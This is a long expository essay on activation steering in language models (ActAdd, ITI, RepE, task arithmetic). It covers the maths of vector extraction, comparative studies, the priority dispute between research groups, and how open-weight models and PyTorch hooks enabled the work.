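They demonstrated this on GPT-2-XL with stories in three genres by checking which words lay closest to each genre's average activation. Fantasy, science fiction and sport all gave the same list, beginning with "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". After they subtracted the average activation over a sample of ordinary training text, the fantasy vector gave "enchanted", "mystical" and "magical", and the sports vector gave words like "victorious".

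Jorgensen and colleagues call this mean-centring. It needs no opposite prompt, which is useful because fantasy has no obvious opposite. They suggest that ActAdd and RepE may do the same thing implicitly. The algebra supports them, since subtracting one member of a pair from the other gives

(a₊ − a₋)·f + (n₊ − n₋),

and b has cancelled. The difference of means in ITI removes b in the same way, though within a single head.

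Mean-centring and the centring step in PCA can have opposite effects. Mean-centring subtracts the average activation, which removes the offset that every text shares. When PCA is run on activation differences, its centring step subtracts the average difference, and with it the average of (a₊ − a₋)·f, which is the signal the user wants.

### Whether the extraction rules agree on real models

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, put CAA, RepE and ITI into one framework and asked which rule is best. They prove that the average difference μ is the vector that brings the "without" activations closest to their "with" partners in squared distance. The reason is that, for any vector v,

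E‖d − v‖² = E‖d − μ‖² + ‖μ − v‖²,

where d is the difference within a pair and E is the average over pairs. Only the last term depends on v, and it is zero when v = μ. The theorem is sound, but it concerns distances between activations. A vector that reduces this distance most need not change the text most.

They then steered a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model on seven behaviours, such as refusing requests and seeking wealth, using the same layer for every method. The average difference had the highest accuracy on all seven. On refusal it reached 90%, compared with 80% for a classifier's direction and 64% for PCA on the differences. On a self-awareness test the three methods reached 80%, 36% and 32%, in the same order.

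These gaps probably overstate how far the original methods differ. Im and Li's formula for RepE takes all the differences in the same direction, while Zou and colleagues used alternating signs or random pairs. Im and Li also scale the PCA vector to length 1 and multiply it by at most 3, but leave the average difference at its natural length, so the test mixes the effects of direction and size. For ITI, they use the probe direction, which Li and colleagues had already found worse than the difference of means.

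Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, found the opposite ranking. They steered three chat models of 7 to 9 billion weights towards behaviours such as mentioning a given object or answering in emoji. When they built vectors from positive and negative examples, PCA beat the average on every model, with success rates of 0.77 against 0.60 on Gemma, 0.48 against 0.35 on Llama and 0.65 against 0.58 on Qwen. PCA can do this, even with centring, if the pairs differ mainly in how strongly they show the property. The differences then point the same way but vary in length, so they still vary most along that direction. In the worked example, they vary in direction instead.

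The choice of activations mattered at least as much as the choice of rule. Ye and colleagues kept the rules fixed and varied the texts and token positions that the activations came from. Average success across models and rules ranged from 0.20, using the mean activation over the tokens of an answer that already showed the behaviour, to 0.48, using the last token of a prompt that asked for it. They conclude that good vectors come from activations just before a model shows a behaviour, rather than from text that already shows it.

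When they also subtracted the activations for the same closing question and answer opening without the instruction, PCA and the average scored within 0.05 of each other on every model. These scores use the best layer and strength for each condition, so they measure potential, not what a user would get on a first attempt. Still, the near-tie suggests that the rules converge when the examples isolate the property well.

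The 2023 methods read activations at different places. Zou and colleagues read a concept at the end of a template, just before the model would answer, while Li and colleagues read the last token of a finished answer. Ye and colleagues did not test ITI, Li and colleagues' method, but their results suggest that the choice of where to read may separate the methods more than the formulas do.

### One pair or hundreds, with or without labels

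ActAdd uses a single contrast pair, while CAA averages over hundreds. How far a single pair's vector is from the average depends on how similar the pairs' vectors are. In the worked example, pair A is only 8° from the average, but pair C gives (1, 2), which is 45° away.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied how agreement between pairs affects CAA, using 36 sets of questions about a model's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the differences from individual pairs pointed in similar directions. Braun also built vectors for the same behaviour from seven types of prompt. These vectors pointed in different directions but performed about equally well overall. So when the pairs agree, using one pair and using hundreds are the same method with different amounts of noise. Averaging pairs that disagree still gives a vector,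 but there may be no single direction for it to estimate.

The methods differ more sharply in their use of labels. In ActAdd, the user supplies the labels by deciding which prompt is positive and which is negative, and ITI needs answers that people have marked true or false. RepE can ignore labels until the last step. *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark of steering methods, includes a version of RepE's procedure that pools all the activations, pairs them at random and applies centred PCA to the normalised differences. If the two classes are equally large, about half of the pairs come from two texts of the same class, so their differences have little to do with the property.

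The procedure can still work, but only if the property is the main thing that varies among the texts. If they also differ in length or subject, PCA may find one of those differences instead. Im and Li saw something similar when they plotted activations for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction. The direction that PCA found was almost perpendicular to the one that separated the two groups. When unlabelled extraction succeeds, it therefore supports a stronger version of the direction claim, that the concept is a dominant source of variation in suitable texts, which ActAdd and ITI don't test.

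### Vectors found by optimisation

The 2022 method of Subramani and colleagues is the hardest to count as part of a single discovery, because Turner and colleagues define their contribution by contrast with it. But the two methods are closer than that suggests. Subramani and colleagues computed their sentiment offset as a difference of means a year before ActAdd, and used a search only to find the vectors they averaged.

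Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, compared both ways of finding a steering vector on one task. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a planted hint towards a wrong answer, such as the supposed opinion of a Stanford professor, and tried to make the models mention the hint in their reasoning. They built two vectors as average differences, one from the model's own responses and one from templates. They found two more by gradient descent, adjusting each vector until the steered model gave a target text high probability. On Gemma-3 12B, with questions from the MMLU benchmark, all four vectors raised the share of responses that mentioned the hint by 24 to 28 percentage points. The two average-difference vectors pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.80 (1 means the same direction and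 0 means perpendicular).

The similarity between the four vectors' effects is informative only for that model. On Gemma-3 4B, none of the vectors had much effect, so their effects could hardly have differed.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, offer an explanation for why different vectors can have the same effect. Let J be the matrix that turns a small change in activations into the resulting change in the next-token scores. If some vector v₀ has no effect on the scores, so that J·v₀ = 0, then

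J(v + v₀) = J·v,

and the two vectors v and v + v₀ steer identically. A model that ignores many directions in its activations therefore allows many equivalent steering vectors. The argument is exact only for small changes, where a single matrix describes the model's response well.

Their experiments are less convincing. They compared the average difference with the first principal component of the activations themselves, for five traits on two models. The cosine similarities ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, but the steered outputs scored almost the same on each trait. However, they compared the two vectors only with each other, not with the unsteered model, so the scores would also be similar if neither vector had much effect. That is a plausible explanation for the most striking case, in which two sentiment vectors 123° apart gave similar results.

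Optimised and extracted vectors thus support the same addition claim. The vectors that Braun built from different types of prompt differ in direction but perform about equally well. These results count against the idea that each concept has exactly one correct direction, but they are consistent with the looser idea that some direction for the concept exists and that adding it works. Researchers still separate methods that search for a vector from those that don't. For example, the catalogue of methods in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) lists CAA and PCA under optimisation-free steering and puts directly optimised methods in a separate group.

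### Task arithmetic

In December 2022, between the two waves of steering papers, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues published *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. It is easy to mistake for the same idea, because it also subtracts, scales and adds vectors. The user fine-tunes a model on a task and subtracts the original weights from the new ones. The result is a task vector, which the user can add to the original weights with a chosen strength λ:

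θ' = θ + λ·(θ_tuned − θ).

Here θ is all the model's weights. A positive λ strengthens the task, a negative one weakens it, and users can add several task vectors.

The resemblance lies in the arithmetic. A task vector has as many entries as the model has weights, and the user can obtain it only by training, so task arithmetic offers no support for the extraction claim. It also acts differently on the text. If a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, editing the matrix by ΔW gives

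(W + λΔW)x = Wx + λΔW·x,

so the change depends on x. A fixed steering vector adds the same c·v to every input. Li and colleagues accordingly list task arithmetic among the weight-editing methods, which they contrast with steering vectors.

Changing activations and changing weights are equivalent in one case. Many networks add a constant, called a bias, to the output of a layer, and the bias is itself a weight. Permanently adding the steering vector c·v to the bias has exactly the same effect as adding it at every token at run time. This works for ITI's constant vectors if the user wants them on the prompt as well as the answer. It does not work for ActAdd, which changes only a few token positions, or for RepE's contrast vector, which the user recomputes for each input.

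## Whether the groups worked independently

The three 2023 methods use nearly the same extraction step. Several groups could have discovered it separately, or one group could have discovered it and the others adopted it.

### What counts as independent

The sociologist Robert Merton used the term multiple discovery for similar discoveries by scientists working independently. In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), he argued that this is the normal pattern in science, and that a discovery with only one discoverer is the exception that needs explaining. He reasoned that discoveries depend on knowledge and tools that many scientists share, so once these are in place, several people are likely to take the same next step.

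On this view, two groups can draw on the same earlier research and still be independent. The relations between any two groups therefore fall into three cases:

- No contact: neither group knew the other's work, and they started from different research.
- Shared sources: neither group used the other's result, but both started from the same papers or talked to the same people.
- Building on another group: one group knew the other's result while doing its own work, and used it.

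The first two cases are multiple discoveries and the last is ordinary scientific progress. Readers can't tell them apart by citations, because a citation shows what a group knew when it released its paper, which may be months after it had the idea. Merton counted footnotes as evidence of independence when scientists reported in them that they had finished an experiment and then found that someone else had already reached the same conclusion.

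Machine-learning conferences also offer a standard for "near-simultaneous", because their reviewers have to decide which papers an author should have compared with. For 2023, NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences, treated papers that appeared online within two months of a submission as contemporaneous and told reviewers not to reject the submission for comparing badly with them. ICLR, another large conference, allowed four months for its 2024 meeting, counted from the date of peer-reviewed publication, and excused authors who did not know of papers that existed only as preprints (papers posted online before peer review). These rules govern what reviewers may demand and cannot establish who came up with which idea, but they do show how long researchers in the field think a colleague can reasonably fail to notice a new result.

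### The dates

The table lists the four methods and the earlier projects that contributed to them. Two of these projects studied systems that don't process ordinary text: a network trained on moves from the board game Othello and a small agent that learned to find cheese in a maze.

| Date | What appeared |
|---|---|
| 10 May 2022 | Steering vectors found by gradient descent |
| October 2022 | The Othello network |
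| December 2022 | Contrast-consistent search and task arithmetic |
| March 2023 | Two posts on steering the maze agent |
| 13 May 2023 | ActAdd, as a forum post |
| 6 June 2023 | ITI, as a preprint |
| 20 August 2023 | ActAdd, as a preprint |
| 2 October 2023 | RepE, as a preprint |

ITI came 24 days after the ActAdd post, well inside both conferences' windows. The ActAdd post came a year after the 2022 paper, so those two are not near-simultaneous under any rule. RepE came 118 days after ITI, just inside four months. It came 142 days after the ActAdd post, which is outside four months, but only 43 days after the ActAdd paper, which is inside two. Whether RepE is concurrent with ActAdd therefore depends on whether a forum post counts as a publication, which people were already arguing about in May 2023.

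### Who cited whom

In their August paper, Turner and colleagues write that Li's group "independently developed a similar method". They had little reason to be generous, since their own post came first and they would have gained more credit by presenting ITI as a follow-up. But as outsiders to Li's project, they could not know first-hand how it began. Their wording also varies. The paper's introduction lists ITI among the "past work" that needs labelled data or backward passes, while the later section on related research groups ITI with ActAdd as the methods that compute a steering vector directly instead of searching for it.

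The first version of ITI already cites the May forum post. The citation reads "Turner et al., 2023", but the reference list gives the post's title, and the ActAdd paper did not exist yet. So at least one member of Li's group knew of the post within 24 days. Li and colleagues mention it once, next to the 2022 paper by Subramani and colleagues, as previous work in which trained or hand-selected steering vectors changed the style of a model's text. They don't describe it as concurrent or claim to have worked independently of it.

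Another post, which opens "Steering GPT-2-XL by adding an activation vector introduced activation engineering", says ITI recently complemented the ActAdd results with a "similarly computed" vector. That wording fits either account of how ITI began.

The two groups also had acquaintances in common. Both the ActAdd post and the first version of ITI thank Chris Olah and Neel Nanda, two researchers who study the internal workings of neural networks. News of one project could therefore have reached the other group before either project was public, though the acknowledgements do not show what anyone discussed or when.

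Li's group also read the sites where Turner's team published. The May post appeared on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites. The first version of ITI cites that post, a 2022 Alignment Forum post about TruthfulQA scores, and a 2023 post by Fabien Roger about the limits of contrast-consistent search. Li and colleagues took a technique from Roger's post. After training a probe on an attention head, they trained a second one whose direction had to be perpendicular to the first, and used the pair to plot true and false answers in two dimensions. This borrowing makes it more plausible that the group had also seen the maze posts from March, though they don't cite them.

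Zou and colleagues cite both ActAdd and ITI. They also ran a variant of ActAdd as a baseline in their main TruthfulQA test, so by October they knew the method well enough to reimplement it and claim to have improved on it.

### How Turner's team arrived at activation addition

The maze agent was a convolutional network, a type usually used for images, with 3.7 million weights. Reinforcement learning had trained it to reach a piece of cheese. In March 2023, Turner's team published a way to redirect it without further training:

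1. Run the network on a maze that contains the cheese, and save the activations at one layer.
2. Run it on the same maze with the cheese removed, and save the activations again.
3. Subtract the second set from the first. The result is the "cheese vector".
4. While the agent is moving through a maze, add or subtract this vector at the same layer.

When the team subtracted the cheese vector, the agent behaved much as if the cheese were not there. Adding the vector had little effect. They made a second vector from a maze with and without an extended path to the top-right corner. Adding this one drew the agent to that corner, while subtracting it had little effect. Both vectors still worked when the agent was elsewhere in the maze or in a different maze, and the team could apply them together.

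ActAdd uses the same method, with the prompts "Love" and "Hate" in place of the two mazes. In a post about the maze agent, Turner had already conjectured that techniques this simple could change many of the properties that matter for alignment without retraining. His team at first called the method "algebraic value editing". Someone set up prediction markets on whether it would work, and the team settled them in the May post. The general idea was therefore public before the GPT-2 results, and anyone who followed the maze work could have tried it on a language model.

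Researchers used subtraction earlier in image models. In *Sampling Generative Networks* (2016), Tom White worked with networks that generate a face from a list of numbers called a latent vector. He averaged the latent vectors of smiling faces and subtracted the average for faces that were not smiling, which gave him a "smile vector" he could add to any other face. Seven years later, the same difference of means worked best for ITI. White also found a problem that affects contrast pairs in language models. Women in his photographs smiled more often than men, so the smile vector also made faces look less masculine until he balanced the two groups by gender.

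Turner and colleagues say a 2015 image method used an algebraic approach "very similar to ours", and they also credit the word-vector arithmetic of 2013. They think ActAdd is distinctive because it computes the vector with forward passes instead of learning it, acts on activations instead of word vectors or weights, and lets users specify what they want in ordinary language.

### How Li's group arrived at inference-time intervention

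Kenneth Li, the first author of ITI, was editing activations before the maze posts. In the Othello project, he and his co-authors trained a GPT-style network on lists of game moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They used probes to show that the network's activations held the state of the board. When they altered the activations so that the probes read a different board, the network's predicted moves changed to suit the new position. They made each alteration by gradient descent, so the result supports the addition claim more than the extraction claim.

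Li and colleagues class ITI as "activation editing", along with an April 2023 paper by Hernandez, Li (a different Li) and Andreas. Hernandez and colleagues edited facts in GPT-J by adding an optimised vector to a single residual stream. Li and colleagues describe ITI as finer-grained because it changes only a few attention heads.

Their other starting point was research from 2022 that had found that a model can often judge an answer correctly even when it does not produce that answer. But Li and colleagues thought it unclear whether the directions found by contrast-consistent search had any causal role, or were merely correlated with the way a model processes truth. The natural test is to shift the activations along a direction and see whether the answers change, and ITI does this by applying the shift while the model writes.

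The two groups thus used the same operation for different reasons. Turner's team wanted to redirect an agent's goals, while Li's group wanted to find out whether a direction identified by a classifier affected the model's behaviour. Their methods reflect these motives. ActAdd starts from two handwritten prompts, and ITI starts from a labelled dataset and more than a thousand probes.

The two groups still shared sources. Both name the Plug and Play Language Model, a 2019 system by Dathathri and colleagues, as a predecessor. It uses a separate classifier to score how well the text fits a target such as a topic, and at each step runs a backward pass to shift the model's activations towards a higher score. Both groups also cite the 2022 steering vectors. The Othello network links them more directly. In March 2023, Nanda found that he could change its predicted moves by adding or subtracting vectors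 along directions from linear probes. Turner's team discuss this result in their May post and treat it as activation addition with learned vectors.

ITI most resembles ActAdd in subtracting averages, but Li's group give a separate source for the idea. They relate the shift between the two means to a standard deep learning operation that adjusts the mean and spread of activations. One of the papers they cite for it uses the operation to transfer artistic style between images. They don't mention word-vector research, which Turner's team and Zou's group both count among their sources. If anything in ITI came from the May post, it was most likely the difference of means, but their account of where it came from is plausible without the post.

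### The dispute over credit under the May post

One reader of the ActAdd post called it the most impressive concrete achievement in alignment they had seen. Another commenter, posting as Dan H, asked for a more thorough discussion of related work. He had looked for task arithmetic, a December 2022 method that adds and subtracts differences between weights, and found it mentioned only in one sentence of a footnote.

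Dan H is Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety and the last-listed author of the RepE paper. The address of his LessWrong profile contains his full name, and the Dan H profile on the EA Forum, a related site, lists Hendrycks's personal website.

Hendrycks had complained partly because a break in the page led him to think that the literature review ended after two papers. Turner replied that it cited fourteen, some of them in footnotes. He then moved those citations into the main text and added a paragraph on task arithmetic. Hendrycks's more serious question was about the forum's readers. If task arithmetic was a similar idea, researchers outside the alignment community had published it five months earlier, and he asked what the readers' high praise for the later version implied about them.

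Another commenter answered that a task vector requires fine-tuning, with many backward passes over a lot of data, while ActAdd needs only a forward pass on a tiny amount of text. The same commenter added that combining weights was not original to task arithmetic either. Users of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, had been adding and subtracting capabilities this way since October 2022.

This raised the question of which date counts. Hendrycks replied that papers take months to write, so it was not obvious who had been first in every sense. The usual standard, he wrote, is the date a full-length paper first appears on arXiv, the main preprint server, and by that standard task arithmetic came first. He noted that conferences are stricter and count only published papers as prior work. Without such a rule, he thought, researchers would race to post snippets before doing careful, extensive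 science.

His worry about incentives is reasonable, but the rule gives an odd result when applied to ActAdd and ITI. Turner's team published their forum post 24 days before ITI appeared on arXiv, but their own arXiv paper came 75 days after ITI. Li's group could have used the arXiv order to claim priority, but instead cited the post as previous work. A dated forum post is as good as a preprint for showing that someone had an idea by a certain day. The August paper added systematic experiments that the post lacked, including the large OpenWebText evaluation and a check that steering did not damage the model's general knowledge.

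Task arithmetic came before ActAdd, but Turner's team sought priority only for their extraction method. Task arithmetic does not pre-empt that claim, because a task vector requires training. Subramani and colleagues had also used such arithmetic to change a language model's behaviour seven months before task arithmetic, by subtracting averaged sentiment vectors.

A third participant made a better case against the novelty of ActAdd. He had also found it hard to tell whether the post differed from task arithmetic, and after an hour of reading he set out why. In his view, three choices that the post treated as important were variations on one idea:

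- Whether to average or to learn the direction matters little, since averaging is roughly one step of gradient descent.
- Whether to change activations or weights matters little, since an idea that works for one usually works for the other.
- Whether the model handles images or text matters little, since most of the earlier work was on images and much of it carried over.

He concluded that Turner's team had adapted well-explored ideas to a new use and objected to their calling activation additions a "new way" of interacting with language models.

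Averaging amounts to one training step for a linear probe that starts from zero weights, at least when the two groups are balanced. But that step would only begin a search, and the post claimed that nobody needs to continue it. The point about weights and activations is weaker, since the two kinds of edit are equivalent only when the same vector is added at every token. The comparison with images is the strongest, because White's smile vector comes from the same kind of subtraction. In their own review, Turner's team note that White worked with image models and averaged over many examples, while ActAdd uses a single pair of prompts.

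Turner thanked him and said the comment would probably improve both the post and the paper. Others described related work of their own. One described a 2022 paper that built a "type vector" from words in a model's vocabulary to influence the type of its output. Another, from a laboratory at the University of Chicago, pointed to a method for editing concepts in image generators by similar arithmetic. Several people had separately arrived at related results, as Merton would have expected.

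### A verdict for each pair

Turner's team published their method in a May post, before ITI was public, and the August ActAdd paper uses the same method, so they did not take it from Li's group. It is unclear whether Li's group took anything from the May post.

The NeurIPS 2023 deadline is strong evidence that ITI was developed independently of the ActAdd post. ITI appeared at that conference, and full papers were due on 17 May, four days after the post. The June preprint still has the acknowledgements heading that NeurIPS prescribes, which suggests it was based on the submission. Four days is enough time to add a citation or a sentence, but hardly enough to probe every attention head in LLaMA-7B, sweep two settings, run several baselines and have people rate the answers. The submitted version may have differed from the June one, and Li's group could have read the March posts. Still, the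 group had most likely nearly finished when the ActAdd post appeared, and then credited it. That makes ActAdd and ITI a multiple discovery with shared sources.

Turner and colleagues knew of the 2022 method by the time they published ActAdd. They credit Subramani and colleagues, together with Hernandez, Li and Andreas, with pioneering activation engineering. They also use the 2022 paper's term, "steering vector", and count its results as evidence for their own view that concepts are linear in activation space. But their technique came from their work on the maze agent, where they had already used subtraction and forward passes. Nothing in the record shows whether they had read the 2022 paper by March 2023, but they seem to have reached addition by their own route. Because the 2022 paper had been public for a year before ActAdd, the two were not near-simultaneous discoveries.

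ITI has a similar relationship to the 2022 method. Li and colleagues cite it in a single sentence and take neither their probes nor their choice of attention heads from it. ITI developed instead from the Othello network study, which appeared five months after the 2022 paper and edited activations to test a hypothesis.

RepE is not independent of ActAdd. Hendrycks disputed the May post's account of earlier work almost five months before his own group's paper came out, and that paper cites ActAdd and tests a version of it. This does not show that RepE began with the post. In the same exchange, Hendrycks wrote that he had seen a good number of papers steering with latent arithmetic over the previous year, so he already knew the idea. The reading half of RepE, which uses templates and principal components, also has no counterpart in ActAdd.

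The exchange may have influenced RepE. When the other commenter pointed out that ActAdd needs far fewer resources than task arithmetic, Hendrycks asked whether it also performed worse, and said it would be nice if authors provided such comparisons. The commenter agreed that comparing the two directly would be sensible. The RepE paper doesn't test task arithmetic, but it compares an ActAdd variant with LoRRA, which changes the weights, in a TruthfulQA table. Hendrycks later explained in a comment that the name "representation engineering" covers both weights and activations, and that many of the best-performing methods change the weights. His question from May 2023 is consistent with his group's October programme, but this doesn't prove that either led to the other.

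The link between RepE and ITI is looser. Zou and colleagues cite ITI and also test on TruthfulQA, but they left ITI out of their comparison and used different models and a different way of finding directions. They had four months to react to the ITI preprint, but much of their work could already have been under way. Without drafts or project records, outsiders can't tell which parts predate ITI. It is safe to conclude that RepE is not an independent discovery of steering for truthfulness, since Zou and colleagues knew of ITI when they published. They may well have developed their reading method independently.

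RepE appeared in October 2023, seventeen months after the 2022 paper. By then, researchers had learned of steering vectors from several sources, including the ActAdd paper, so whether Zou's group took the idea directly from Subramani and colleagues matters little to the question of independence.

Only one of the six pairs, ActAdd and ITI, is therefore both near-simultaneous and probably independent. Turner's team also credit Merullo and colleagues (2023) with parallel work that spring on how models recall capital cities. In one case, a feed-forward module added a vector that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw", and adding the same vector in an unrelated context could turn "China" into "Beijing". This vector also required no search, because the model had computed it during an ordinary forward pass.

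### Function vectors and task vectors

A clearer example of multiple discovery came in October 2023, three weeks after RepE. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) and *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) both studied in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from a few examples in its prompt. Given "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", a model will usually continue with "slow". Both groups found that the model condenses the examples into a vector that represents the task, and that a user can insert this vector into a new run without examples.

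The two groups used different methods. Todd and colleagues identified the attention heads with the largest causal effect on the model's answers, averaged each head's output over many prompts for the same task, and summed the averages. For GPT-J they used ten heads. Adding the sum to the residual stream makes the model perform the task on a new word, which is very nearly what ITI does for truthfulness. Hendel and colleagues took the activation at the last token of a prompt with examples, at one middle layer, and used it to replace the activation at the same place in a run without examples. Replacement discards the original activation, so their method is not a case of h' = h + c·v.

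The preprints went online on 23 and 24 October, so neither group could have built on the other's paper, even if one cited the other afterwards. Their shared sources are easy to find, because many researchers were by then trying to explain in-context learning with the same open models. There is also a personal link to the earlier cluster, since David Bau, senior author on the function-vector paper, co-wrote the Othello paper with Kenneth Li.

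Less was already public about function vectors than about activation steering. No forum post had described function vectors five months before the preprints, and no earlier paper had added optimised versions of them to a model's activations under the same name. However, Hendel and colleagues called their activations "task vectors", a name already used in task arithmetic for differences between weights.

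## Open-weight models and hook-based software

Merton expected several people to take the same next step once they shared the knowledge and tools for it. If this explains why ActAdd and ITI appeared 24 days apart, something both groups needed should have become available shortly before. The candidates are open-weight models, software for reading and changing activations, low cost, and interest from alignment researchers.

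### A test for causes

Each candidate faces three questions:

1. Did it change shortly before 2023? A condition that had held since 2019 can't explain on its own why the method appeared when it did.
2. Did each group rely on it? If a group did without it, it can't explain that group's work.
3. Did anyone succeed without it? If so, it wasn't necessary, though it may still have helped.

Open-weight models and hook-based software may have played different roles in the method's first appearance and in its later spread. A library released in 2024 played no part in inventing a method published in 2023, but it may have introduced many current users to the method.

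The test is better at ruling candidates out than at confirming them. It covers only four groups, and because it takes the candidates one at a time, it can miss conditions that mattered only in combination.

### Why steering needs access to activations

To apply h' = h + c·v, a user has to read a model's activations to compute v, then change them while the model runs. Most people reach commercial models through an interface that accepts and returns text, sometimes with the probabilities of a few likely tokens. That is enough for prompting, but it doesn't give users access to the residual stream. Turner and colleagues note that this rules out steering by the users of commercial models, although the company running a model could still do it. Li and colleagues think ITI could work on any GPT-style system, also on the condition that the user has access to its activations and computation.

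With an open-weight model, users download the weights and run the forward passes on a machine they control. Every activation passes through that machine's memory, where a program can copy or overwrite it. This doesn't require a permissive licence. Meta at first gave LLaMA only to researchers who applied for it, while almost anyone who accepted the terms could download Llama 2.

### Which models the groups used

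| Work | Model | Model released | Time between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subramani and colleagues, May 2022 | GPT-2, smallest size | February 2019 | 3 years 3 months |
| ActAdd post, May 2023 | GPT-2-XL | November 2019 | 3 years 6 months |
| ITI, June 2023 | LLaMA-7B | February 2023 | 3 months |
| ITI, June 2023 | Alpaca and Vicuna | March 2023 | 2 to 3 months |
| RepE, October 2023 | LLaMA-2-Chat (7, 13 and 70 billion weights) | July 2023 | 2 to 3 months |
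| ActAdd revision, November 2023 | GPT-J-6B | June 2021 | 2 years 5 months |
| ActAdd revision, November 2023 | LLaMA-13B | February 2023 | 9 months |

All four groups used open-weight models, but only the ITI and RepE groups got their first results on new ones. Turner's team added LLaMA-13B later to check a method that already worked.

Turner and colleagues tried the small and medium sizes of GPT-2 before GPT-2-XL, but could not tell whether poor results came from the activation additions or from the models themselves. Subramani and colleagues had succeeded with the smallest size, probably because their main test compared the output with a known sentence. ActAdd needs a model that writes coherently enough for a reader to notice a change of mood or topic. Turner and colleagues write that even GPT-2-XL is not sophisticated enough to show how ActAdd affects reasoning, but it could show steering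 toward topics such as weddings and love, and it had been publicly available since 2019.

### How a hook works

PyTorch, the open-source library in which researchers build most language models, represents a network as a set of modules, with one for each layer and smaller ones inside. A hook is a function that a user attaches to a module. Each time the module runs, PyTorch also runs the function on the module's inputs or outputs. The function can save a copy of these numbers or replace them, in which case the rest of the network uses the new numbers. The model's code and weights stay the same.

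ActAdd needs one hook to read activations and another to add the vector. Here is its "Love" minus "Hate" vector in pseudocode, with c = 5 at layer 6:

```
def save(h):
    saved = copy(h)
    return h

def steer(h):
    if h has only one row:
        return h
    h[first 3 rows] = h[first 3 rows] + 5 * v
    return h

hook = attach(save, before layer 6)
run("Love ")
h_plus = saved
run("Hate")
h_minus = saved
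remove(hook)

v = h_plus - h_minus

hook = attach(steer, before layer 6)
generate("I hate you because")
remove(hook)
```

Here h is a grid with one row per token and, in GPT-2-XL, 1,600 columns. GPT-2's tokenizer splits "Hate" into "H" and "ate", so "Love" needs a space after it to make two tokens as well. With the marker token in front, each prompt fills three rows.

The hook checks for a single row because the first forward pass handles the whole prompt, while each later pass usually handles only the newest token and reuses stored results for the earlier ones. ActAdd changes only the front of the prompt, so the hook must skip the later passes. ITI shifts every new token, so a programmer would drop the check. They would also attach the hook to the attention module inside the layer.

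With this vector, GPT-2-XL finished "I hate you because" with a declaration of love, while the unsteered model produced an insult. For each demonstration, Turner and colleagues generated three completions with steering and three without, and printed the pair they found most compelling.

### The tools behind the three 2023 methods

Turner and colleagues list TransformerLens 1.4.0, a library for studying the internals of language models, among the software they used. Joseph Bloom and Neel Nanda date the library to 2022 in its citation. Its versions of GPT-2 and other models have built-in access points, so users can attach hooks without working out how each model's code arranges its layers.

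The code for ITI credits baukit, David Bau's toolkit. *baukit github*, an undated wiki page and a weak source, describes it as a lightweight way to trace PyTorch models and intervene in them. Bau had already co-written the Othello paper with Kenneth Li, so the ITI group could easily have learned of baukit through him.

Zou's group wrote its own code. The safety library panda-guard contains a file adapted from the group's RepE repository (Floyed, 2024, *Source code for panda_guard.role.defenses.repe_utils.rep_control_reading_vec*). The file defines a module called WrappedBlock, which encloses a transformer layer and can inject a chosen vector into its activations without using a hook.

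The three groups used three different tools. TransformerLens was new enough to explain the timing, but only Turner's team relied on it. All three tools depend on PyTorch letting a programmer run code between two layers, which it already did when OpenAI released GPT-2-XL.

### Did open models bring the method about?

The evidence for a connection comes from ITI and RepE. Li's group started from the idea that a model may know an answer it doesn't give, which presupposes a model that knows a fair number of answers. Their main result came from Alpaca, an instruction-following model that was then less than three months old. RepE depended even more directly on newer models. Zou and colleagues chose chat models for finding functions such as honesty because these functions emerge from instruction tuning, which GPT-2 has not had. Researchers outside the large companies did not have good open chat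 models until 2023.

The main objection to explaining the 2023 timing by open-weight models and hook-based software is that someone could have used them to subtract the activations of two prompts, as ActAdd does, in 2020. ActAdd's first version needed GPT-2-XL and a way to change activations in PyTorch, both of which had been available for three and a half years. The Plug and Play Language Model was already changing GPT-2's activations in 2019.

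The objection also has some force against ITI. Contrast-consistent search had already found truthful directions in several models older than LLaMA in 2022. Li and colleagues, who describe their method as general, could have trained their probes on GPT-J, which had been open since 2021. None of the four works tried ITI on GPT-J, so it is unknown whether the gains on TruthfulQA would have been large enough to attract attention. They might not have been, since ITI raised Alpaca's combined score by far more than it raised LLaMA-7B's, which suggests that instruction-tuned models have more to gain.

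All four groups therefore seem to have needed open weights, but these had been available for too long to explain why the work appeared in 2023. LLaMA better explains the timing of ITI and RepE. But ActAdd and ITI are the pair that were probably independent and near-simultaneous, so a common trigger would have to explain both. LLaMA did not prompt ActAdd, which grew out of work on a maze agent and succeeded on a model from 2019. Either the groups shared some other trigger, or the two dates are close partly by luck.

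### Copying and checking the method

The evidence that open models mattered is stronger for the period after the method became public. After "some debugging", a reader of the May post got ActAdd running on LLaMA-7B in Google Colab, which runs code on Google's machines through a web browser. The "Love" minus "Hate" vector worked, to the reader's surprise, but the vector for moving things between Paris and Rome did not. Turner's team later reported the same failure on LLaMA-13B. The reader then noticed that Ulisse Mini, a member of the team, had already published a better notebook for ordinary downloaded models. Another commenter described a way of steering towards French, which the team had tried for about an hour without success.

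Neither commenter needed permission or help from the original group, and the first applied the method to a different model from the one in the post. Their reports describe only a few outputs, so they are much weaker evidence than a controlled replication, but they show how easily readers could try the method.

Kenneth Li made ITI even easier to try by building it into a LLaMA-2 model with seven billion weights and posting the result on Hugging Face, a site where people share models. He could build it in because ITI's vectors are constant, so they can be stored in a layer's biases. On the model's page, *honest llama2 chat 7B*, he writes that he didn't have a big enough GPU to do the same for larger versions, and he points readers to the code.

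Zou's group downloaded that model. Someone asked Zou why the RepE paper left ITI out of its comparison and reported his answer in an online discussion. Zou objected that ITI is supervised and trains on TruthfulQA questions, so it isn't a true zero-shot method, but said the group had tried Li's LLaMA-2 model anyway and found that it did worse than their own methods. The account included no figures, so this can't count as a result, but one group could test another's steered model without any contact between them. Neither group could have done its part with a commercial model.

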